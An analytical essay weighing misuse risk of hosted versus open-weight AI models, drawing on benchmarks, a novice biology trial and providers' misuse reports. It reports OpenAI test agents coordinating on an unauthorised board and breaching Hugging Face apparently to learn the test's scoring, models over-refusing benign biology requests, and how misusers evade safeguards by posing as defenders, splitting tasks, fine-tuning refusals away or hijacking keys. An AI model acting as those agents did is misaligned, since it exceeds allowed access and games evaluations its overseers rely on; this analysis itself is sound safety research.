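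Even perfect detection would only measure how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT causes. Some users are already in distress when they open it. The chatbot might make their distress worse, make no difference, or persuade them to call a crisis line. To find out which happens most often, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or track users after good and bad answers.

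OpenAI's other figures come somewhat closer to measuring harm. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91 per cent of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the results don't show that 9 per cent of distressed users get a bad answer. For ordinary use, the company estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 per cent less common, but it did not give the starting rate. There is also some doubt about what counts as a good answer, since the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

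OpenAI has acknowledged cases in which ChatGPT produced content that its safeguards should have blocked, usually because a filter underestimated how serious the content was. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a bad answer in a given week, and that it led 1 per cent of those people to harm themselves when they otherwise would not have. That would be 120 people a week, or more than 6,000 a year. Both percentages are made up, and good answers might prevent more harm than bad ones cause. But the calculation shows why a failure rate that looks negligible in a test can matter a great deal in a product with this many users.

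The aggregate-risk objection to open-weight release usually concerns people who misuse models, so it leaves out this kind of harm, which falls on users in trouble. But small harms still add up across many users, and a critic who accepts that reasoning for fraud or abusive images has no good reason to reject it here. Hosting can also concentrate such harm, because a faulty update reaches every user at once, as happened with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back in 2025.

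OpenAI's figures do not show that hosted models are worse for vulnerable people. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the open-weight use on OpenRouter was for role-play and storytelling, where emotional attachment seems at least as likely as with a general-purpose assistant. Open-weight developers cannot count how many of the people running their models privately are in distress. OpenAI was able to estimate the problem and then update the model for everyone because it hosts ChatGPT.

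### Stronger models and the risk of catastrophe

The tail-risk objection depends less on how many people misuse a model than on what the most dangerous of them could do with it. On this objection, hosted models have a disadvantage that the invented example left out, because the strongest models usually reach the public in hosted form first. In Mozilla's comparison, open models were only about 3 per cent behind closed ones on average, but the gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, its most demanding test of how well a model carries out tasks on its own. According to Carey, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent on that test and the best open model scored 67.9 per cent.

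In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattack capability, the highest level on its scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It was the first hosted model to receive that rating from OpenAI, which began offering it to customers two days later. The generally available version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities.

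Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" with biological and chemical weapons. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons of this kind.

These assessments cover what the models could do, and neither records any harm that customers have done. OpenAI and Anthropic also made them themselves. Both companies have a commercial interest in having powerful models, but admitting danger brings restrictions and scrutiny, so it is hard to say whether any bias would lead them to overstate or understate the risk.

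If the assessments are right, they considerably strengthen the parity reply. In the invented example, each successful misuse was equally dangerous on both models, so the open-weight model was twice as likely to lead to a catastrophe. If the hosted model's greater capability doubled the chance that a successful misuse led to a catastrophe, the two models would be equally risky. If it raised that chance tenfold, the hosted model's yearly risk would be about 4.9 per cent, against 1 per cent for the open-weight model.

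This comparison is between a strong hosted model and a weaker open-weight one, which is what the market usually offers. It does not support publishing the stronger model's weights, because that would also help the people its refusals now stop.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Establishing how much a capable model adds to the chance of catastrophe is much harder than measuring how well it does on a test. The best public evidence in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group had the internet without any AI, and the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

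The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

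Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the group without AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, so it does not show that AI failed to help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

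Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks (95 per cent credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). If that estimate is right, about 87 novices in 1,000 would complete them with AI and 66 without it. But the researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

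The participants had trouble getting reliable help from the models, whose answers often included the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. These findings fit the view that laboratory work depends partly on skills people learn by watching and practising, and that a novice can do less with a model than its score in a virology exam suggests.

The developers' safety filters were switched off during the trial, so its results show roughly what novices could have gained from a hosted model after getting past its filters, or from an open-weight model of similar ability. The gain seems to have been modest for unskilled people using mid-2025 models, which weakens the tail-risk objection to both kinds of release without favouring either.

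Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the finding may not hold today, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The researchers also made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by not asking participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work only during the sessions, and a determined person might persist for longer than eight weeks. Trained biologists and organised groups, who may account for most of the risk, took no part. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

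### An attack without a misuser

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that a closed model can do serious damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

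METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

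Defenders of open models can fairly cite this attack as a rare and serious failure of closed development, although it did far less damage than the catastrophes that the tail-risk objection concerns. No customer asked for the attack or took part in it, so it was not customer misuse, and the number of people who intended harm in the formula for successful misuses was zero. Refusing customers' requests or closing their accounts would have made no difference, so the attack is not evidence of how well those controls work.

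The same accident could also happen in the laboratory of a developer that plans to publish its weights, because that developer will have to test a dangerous model before releasing it. The difference comes after release, when anyone with enough computing power could run hundreds of open-weight agents without proper isolation and the developer could not shut them down. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they had done. But its control of the servers did not prevent the attack, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own systems.

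### What user numbers can settle

The parity reply is clearly right about the number of people exposed to a model. A critic who says that small harms add up across many users has at least as much reason to worry about ChatGPT as about any open-weight model. The Grok images show that harm from a hosted model can be very large. Providers also regularly report finding misusers among their customers. Krikorian argues that the power to revoke access achieves little and writes that the people Amodei fears "were never customers", but that is hard to believe of everyone who might misuse a product with 1.2 billion weekly users.

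Yet having more users does not make each user more dangerous. With 1.2 billion users instead of 1 billion, the hosted model in the invented example would have 600 successful misuses a year, still fewer than the open-weight model's 1,000. If 100 million people ran open-weight models, they would cause as much total misuse as ChatGPT's users if each were 12 times as likely as a ChatGPT user to do harm with the model. Nobody has measured that likelihood for either group, and for the hosted model much of it depends on how often its safeguards stop people who try to get past them.

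## Do jailbreaks make hosted safeguards no better than open ones?

A hosted provider can put three layers between a would-be misuser and harmful help:

- Refusals, which are part of the weights.
- Filters, which run outside the model.
- Limits on modification, which prevent users from retraining the model or let them do so only on the provider's terms.

Z.AI used the first two when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.AI at first gave only selected security partners access and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. But only the trained refusals come with the weights. The screening and monitoring systems run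 on Z.AI's servers, and someone who wants to misuse a downloaded copy has no reason to rebuild them.

Users can also remove the refusals from a downloaded copy. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist this, but the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo their techniques. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in its July 2026 assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are.

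| Layer | Closed model on its provider's servers | Open-weight model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Remain, but users may jailbreak them | Remain, but users may jailbreak them | Users can train them away |
| Filters | The provider can run them | The company can run them | Users can leave them out |
| Limits on modification | The provider sets them | The company sets them, but users can download the weights instead | None |

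Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard holds up better than refusals after a model is downloaded. The Second Key Update describes it as promising for complex harms such as weapons development, but less so for simple ones such as offensive text. However, finding every dangerous passage in large datasets is hard, and leaving out too much can make the model less useful.

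### What a jailbreak costs

Jailbreaks work on hosted models. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models, including hosted ones, and found them all highly vulnerable to adversarial prompts. In the worst cases, fewer than 6 per cent of the answers were safe.

The Second Key Update estimates that attackers given ten attempts succeed about half the time, which is less alarming than it sounds. The estimate comes from developers' own tests of prompt injection, which the Update describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent. The tested models came out between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period.

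Getting one forbidden answer is also much easier than getting reliable help with a long project, which requires either many separate jailbreaks or a universal one. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but a government agency could spend far longer, and the testers may have found jailbreaks that worked on narrower sets of requests. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to send it any jailbreaks they find that get past Fable 5's protections against cyberattacks, so it presumably expects some to exist.

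A provider that learns of a jailbreak can patch it, and the misuser then has to find another. Suppose jailbreaking a hosted model takes 20 hours, removing an open-weight model's refusals also takes 20 hours, and the misuser's project takes 100 days. With the open-weight model, the misuser removes the refusals once, in 20 hours. If the hosted provider patches each jailbreak after 10 days, the misuser needs ten jailbreaks, which take 200 hours. If the provider takes 50 days, the misuser needs two, which take 40 hours. If the provider never finds out, the misuser needs 20 hours with either model.

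These figures are made up, but they show that the ability to patch a jailbreak helps little unless the provider discovers it quickly. A published jailbreak can let everyone bypass a hosted model's safeguards at once, but only until the provider fixes it. Once somebody publishes an open-weight model without its refusals, other people can skip the 20 hours, and the developer can't repair their copies.

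Developers also have to keep spending money on safeguards. The Second Key Update cites some evidence that bypassing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. If that continues, hosted models will keep their advantage only as long as providers are willing to spend more on defence.

### Hosted models that rarely refuse

All of this assumes that the hosted model has substantial safeguards, but some have very few. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them on cyberattack and biology tasks but refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

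SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.AI's own API. Z.AI could have filtered every request, but the model refused none. The model's public weights did not affect this result, and a closed model with the same lack of safeguards would have done no better.

Several American providers also have gaps in their safeguards. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave models three biology tasks: designing DNA fragments, evading the screening that DNA sellers use, and programming a laboratory robot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request to evade screening. Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused about as rarely as the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and an older hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4, never refused. Every model tested outscored the median human expert.

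The differences can be just as large within one company. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models correctly refused high-risk biology prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, scored lowest, at 5.6 per cent. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 41.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1 per cent, because the company puts its strongest protections on its most capable models. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, since weaker models are less able to give dangerous help. But it also means that testing a provider's flagship model reveals little about its other models.

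Repeated attempts can get past even a model with a very high refusal rate. If each prompt had an independent 3.6 per cent chance of getting past Sonnet 4.6, someone who tried 20 different prompts would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. However, its failures don't seem to be independent. In *BioTIER*, a single theme accounted for most of the prompts that the four best models wrongly answered. Misusers might therefore get help with that theme easily but fail repeatedly on anything else.

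Refusals also depend heavily on the setting. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models, seven of them closed. On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 per cent of the time. On another set, neither refused any, and six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62 per cent, and 13 of its refusals came after it noted that it was working on a live production system.

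Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. This makes it hard to predict refusal rates in real use from test results. A model that refuses only when a target looks real might be safer in practice than in tests, but one that refuses more when it detects a test would be more dangerous.

### Refusals before and after someone removes them

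A pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, separates the effect of a model's default behaviour from the effect of removing its refusals. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each prompt asked for help with terrorist activity and stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. They made one attempt per prompt and used no jailbreaks.

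About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what a search engine would. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content, so a test that looked only for refusal language would have overstated their safety. Compliance rose from 17 per cent when the stated purpose was to cause harm to 42 per cent when it was research, although the technical request stayed the same.

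Among models with their safeguards intact, whether a model was open or closed did not determine its safety ranking. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest, with MiniMax close behind. But the testers also included two open-weight models that other people had modified to remove their refusals, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

This supports the parity reply for a casual misuser who asks whichever model is easiest to reach, since a well-trained open-weight model may refuse as often as a hosted one, but it undermines the reply for anyone willing to download a modified copy. The benchmark can't measure how common either kind of misuser is, and four closed models are too few to estimate how closed models behave in general. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers identified.

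In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The authors work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. The choice of attacks may also have favoured Claude, because Anthropic has probably trained and filtered its models against the simple techniques its staff know. More elaborate attacks could narrow the gap. Still, most misusers will try simple methods first, and a safeguard that stops those can prevent much everyday harm even if experts can bypass it.

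Together, the tests show that jailbreaks do not make well-defended hosted models as easy to misuse as open-weight ones. They also do not support the idea that secret weights alone make a model safer. In the formula for successful misuses, the share of misusers who get harmful help is nearly the same for a provider with poor refusals and no working filters as for an open-weight developer, although the provider can still add better safeguards later.

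### Fine-tuning as a way round hosted safeguards

Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this undermines the case for restricting open-weight release. He relies on an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's API, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that the danger extends to any model whose provider offers fine-tuning, and that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness.

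The experiment does show that keeping the weights secret is not enough to preserve a model's refusals. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so it is poor evidence of how current fine-tuning services work. Gomes' argument also treats refusals as though they were the only safeguard. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has to send the training examples to the provider, which then runs the modified model on its own servers. The provider therefore has several chances to intervene:

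- It can refuse to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models, or offer it only to organisations it has checked.
- It can scan the examples and reject harmful ones.
- It can repeat its safety tests on the modified model before the customer gets access.
- It can keep filtering requests and answers, and delete the modified model if the customer misuses it.

The invented hosted model from earlier shows how much the remaining filters might matter. Despite its refusals and filters, 10 per cent of would-be misusers get help. Suppose that the refusals stop 70 per cent of people and the filters stop two-thirds of the rest. If fine-tuning removed the refusals but the filters worked equally well, a third of the people who used it would get help, whereas everyone who tried the open-weight model would. If 5 per cent of the hosted model's would-be misusers had access to fine-tuning, successful misuses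 would rise from 500 to about 560 a year. If all of them had it, there would be about 1,670, well above the open-weight model's 1,000.

The strong form of the parity reply could therefore be true for a provider that offers fine-tuning to everyone and runs weak filters. Wider access would also make the other checks more important, and some are easy to get wrong. Scanning for harmful examples may not be enough, because training on one kind of content can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The Second Key Update describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A safety test could also miss a change that appears only in response to particular prompts.

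A provider that can't solve these problems can still withdraw its fine-tuning service, although legitimate customers would lose something useful. Gomes himself proposes building checks into the chips that run open-weight models, so that some oversight would continue after a download. These checks would restore part of the control that a hosted provider has now, but only on hardware that contained them.

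### Scientists and defenders whom the filters block

Providers could stop more misuse by making their filters stricter, but they would also block more legitimate requests, because many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of them from people who intend harm. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and 5 per cent of the others will stop 90 dangerous questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones.

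Medical researchers seem to face this problem already. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark. On the text questions it answered, it was at least as accurate as every other model in the comparison. Its raw scores on two standard medical tests still made it look worse than earlier Claude models, which had not refused in this way.

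Filters can burden some users much more than the average suggests. Bansal reports that Fable 5's filters divert less than 5 per cent of traffic to a weaker model, which answers instead. Most people will rarely notice this, and a weaker answer is often better than none. But a specialist who works mainly in a sensitive area could be diverted almost every time.

Strict refusals can also make a model look better at recognising danger than it is. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of biology requests that the benchmark's designers classed as benign. It correctly refused 95.5 per cent of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER*. The two benchmarks used different prompts, and *RefusalBench*'s benign set contained only 12, each asked five times, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the model's high *BioTIER* score comes from avoiding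 biology in general. A permissive model's behaviour can also be unstable. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of *RefusalBench*'s prompts in their original form and 86.7 per cent when the researchers presented them differently.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same help, because both have to find flaws in software. Anthropic says it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code, so it can't easily refuse every request an attacker might also make. One solution is to give selected users fewer restrictions. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say it was used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting such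 flaws.

Registration is easier for a large company than for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. But Z.AI can't give defenders the weights without also giving them to attackers, whereas an attacker who wants the least restricted hosted models has to pass as a defender first.

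## What misuse does monitoring catch?

Monitoring mostly acts after a user has received help, unlike refusals and filters, which act before. The hosted provider in the invented example helped some misusers but stopped half of them before they could do harm. Real providers don't seem to have published a comparable figure, but their reports on individual cases show how monitoring works and how far misusers get before anyone notices.

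### From an automated flag to a warning

Anthropic's published cases follow roughly these steps:

1. **Flag.** A classifier, a program trained to recognise certain kinds of content, picks out a request or an answer. Other systems look for suspicious account data, such as traffic from a country where the provider doesn't offer its service.
2. **Account-level review.** A person or another program reads the flagged exchange alongside the rest of the account's activity, to judge whether it is a mistake, a single bad request or part of a larger project.
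3. **Investigation.** Analysts try to work out who is behind the account, which other accounts they use and whom they have targeted.
4. **Action.** The provider closes the accounts or demands proof of identity, and adjusts its classifiers to recognise similar activity.
5. **Sharing.** The provider warns victims, informs the authorities and tells other AI companies whose models the same people are using.

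A classifier that blocks an answer before the user sees it works as a filter and can prevent the harm. If it only raises a flag, the user already has the answer, and later steps can affect only what the user has yet to do. Sharing information about the misuse can help even at a late stage, because a company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and shut the intruder out.

Monitoring is therefore more likely to stop misuse that takes longer. Suppose a provider eventually detects 80 per cent of misusers but needs ten days to ban them. If half of those it detects finish within ten days, it stops only 40 per cent of all misusers in time. Some attacks are much faster. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals started with one developer's stolen token and had full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A biological weapon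 would probably take months to make, so monitoring has a better chance of interrupting it.

### What had already happened when Anthropic noticed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

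By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets, collected login details and extracted data. There is evidence that it had also given other teams lasting access. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The bans could not recover stolen data or remove the intruders from a victim's network, though the warnings may have helped victims remove them. It is also unclear how many of the other targets escaped because Anthropic stepped in. Some attacks would have failed anyway, since Claude sometimes invented findings and reported login details that didn't work. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operators for no more than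 20 minutes, so even a one-day delay in detection would leave enough time for a similar theft. Anthropic has since started building systems meant to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

In several cases in the September 2026 report, users also built tools that a ban couldn't disable. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform still works because it runs on its owner's premises with local AI models. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude.

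Late detection still has some value when the harm is continuing. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks of April 2026. Banning the studio's accounts didn't help those people, but it could protect others if the studio had trouble replacing Claude.

### Bird flu, poxviruses and toxins

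The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to biology. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample. Five of the cases concern biology. In one of these, researchers on a chikungunya project used a platform built to evade Anthropic's controls.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan research on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Such research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain, and a laboratory accident could be disastrous. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the project seemed to be at a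 very early stage.

All of these exchanges were with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers block such work on its stronger models. The two weaker models helped to design studies, analyse data, interpret results and edit text, which Anthropic estimates was limited, mostly clerical help. Both had also done poorly in *BioTIER*. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifiers probably limited the danger more than the monitoring did, because they kept the best models out of the project from the start.

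Anthropic did not establish that the researcher intended harm. The work had a credible institutional setting, and the company describes the people in all five cases as working scientists. The researcher hid behind American servers and an anonymous email address. That looks suspicious, but anyone in the researcher's region would have to disguise their location even for harmless work, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

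The other three cases are more ambiguous still:

- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to find genes whose removal weakens the virus, and the classifiers did not block it.
- A researcher built an atlas of animal venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules acted on targets associated with paralysis.
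- A researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these users were apparently experts working on new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, so it could act without deciding whether the research was misuse. It would have had to decide if a scientist in a permitted country had done the same work.

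Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. The company describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and only some as having notable dual-use potential. The search covered a narrow group of institutions, so it can't be used to estimate how common such work is among Claude's users generally.

### Cases from OpenAI and Google

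Two days before Anthropic's report, Google described a much cruder biological case. Someone had tried to get a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making biological weapons from Gemini, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic regards such an open request as a sign that the misuser is not very sophisticated, since capable people know that providers are watching and make their work look legitimate. Monitoring may therefore be weakest against the skilled people who account for most of the tail risk.

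Most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams and covert influence operations, which matter more for aggregate risk. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people behind them typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The dating-app studio also used several models. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a second model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third made the pictures. Each provider could see only what passed through its own model, and may have needed information from the others to recognise the fraud.

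Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In May 2026 Google reported that AI had probably helped to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw, the first such case it had seen. Google worked with the software's maker to deal with the flaw before the criminals could launch their planned campaign. Techzine's *Google* adds that the company had no evidence that Gemini was used.

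This is evidence that people other than a model's provider can detect its misuse. Investigators can sometimes work backwards from an attack or its tools, whichever model the attacker used. Microsoft's security researchers likewise published details in July 2026 of a hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic later linked to a Russian espionage group using Claude. But outsiders need something to examine, and a biological project still at the planning stage may leave nothing outside the conversation with the model.

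### Misuse that is hard to recognise

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign successfully posed as defenders, which partly supports Kapoor and colleagues' doubt that monitoring can tell attackers from defenders. But Anthropic eventually caught them because the attack went on for so long. Even if a provider can't judge a single request, it may still recognise an attack from the volume and pattern of requests.

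Dividing a project into small requests makes misuse harder to detect. When an Iranian group building malware and fake login pages asked directly for something malicious, Claude refused nine times out of ten. Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the same work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks over several sessions. A Moscow procurement manager's requests for price quotes and tender documents were just as ordinary, but together they helped him evade European trade controls.

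Account-level review is meant to connect the pieces of a task that a misuser has split up. This is harder when the pieces are spread across several accounts, as with the Iranian group, which used free accounts in 16 separate organisations. It may be impossible if the misuser sends the harmless-looking pieces to a hosted model and does the incriminating part on a private one.

Providers also don't store the requests or the model's answers for certain business customers, an arrangement called zero data retention. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but an analyst who becomes suspicious a week later has no conversations to read. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require at least some data retention and evidence of who the user is and where they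 work.

Even when the provider has the text, it may not know who wrote it. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A reviewer looking at one of these accounts might mix up the work of many people, or see only a fragment of one person's project.

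Thieves can also hide behind a legitimate customer. One group used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google has seen a trade in this kind of access, which Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* calls "LLMJacking". Even without deception, a developer can be unable to tell who is using its model if a cloud platform sells access to it and doesn't disclose who the customers are.

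### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if these were all the accounts it caught, the total would be weak evidence of how well its monitoring works. Anthropic would have missed another 832 accounts if it caught half of them, or more than 82,000 if it caught one in a hundred. A rise in bans could also mean either more misuse or better detection.

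The absence of cases can also be hard to interpret. None of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, except for one instance of illicit distillation (secretly training another model on Claude's answers). The stronger safeguards on these models may have kept misusers away, restricted access to Mythos may have left few people able to try, or misusers of the strongest models may have been better at avoiding notice.

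Providers can't count the misusers they missed, but they could estimate the number by hiring testers to carry out realistic misuse projects from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 60 of 100 testers, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60 per cent for people who behave like the testers. The rate might be lower for state spies and higher for careless novices.

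Comparing two independent sources is another way to estimate how many misusers monitoring misses. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 200 misusers, and police and victims separately identify 50 misusers of the same model, 20 of whom the provider had already found. Monitoring has then caught 40 per cent of the second group. If it caught the same share of all misusers, there were about 500 in total, and it missed about 300. This estimate would overstate the share caught if the people whom the police can catch are also the easiest for the provider to spot, which seems likely.

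Either method would be better than a list of successes, but the first method would be more practical for rare dangers. With biological weapons, for example, there should be no second list of victims to compare with the first list.

### A record made mostly by monitored systems

Providers find many of these cases in their own records, so published cases come disproportionately from hosted models, which can make the public record misleading. In the invented example, 1,000 people a year misuse each model, and monitoring catches 500 of those using the hosted one. Suppose police, victims and security firms discover only 20 (2 per cent) of those using the open-weight one. If each discovery leads to a published case, the public record contains 25 times as many cases from the hosted model, even though the open-weight model led to twice as many successful misuses.

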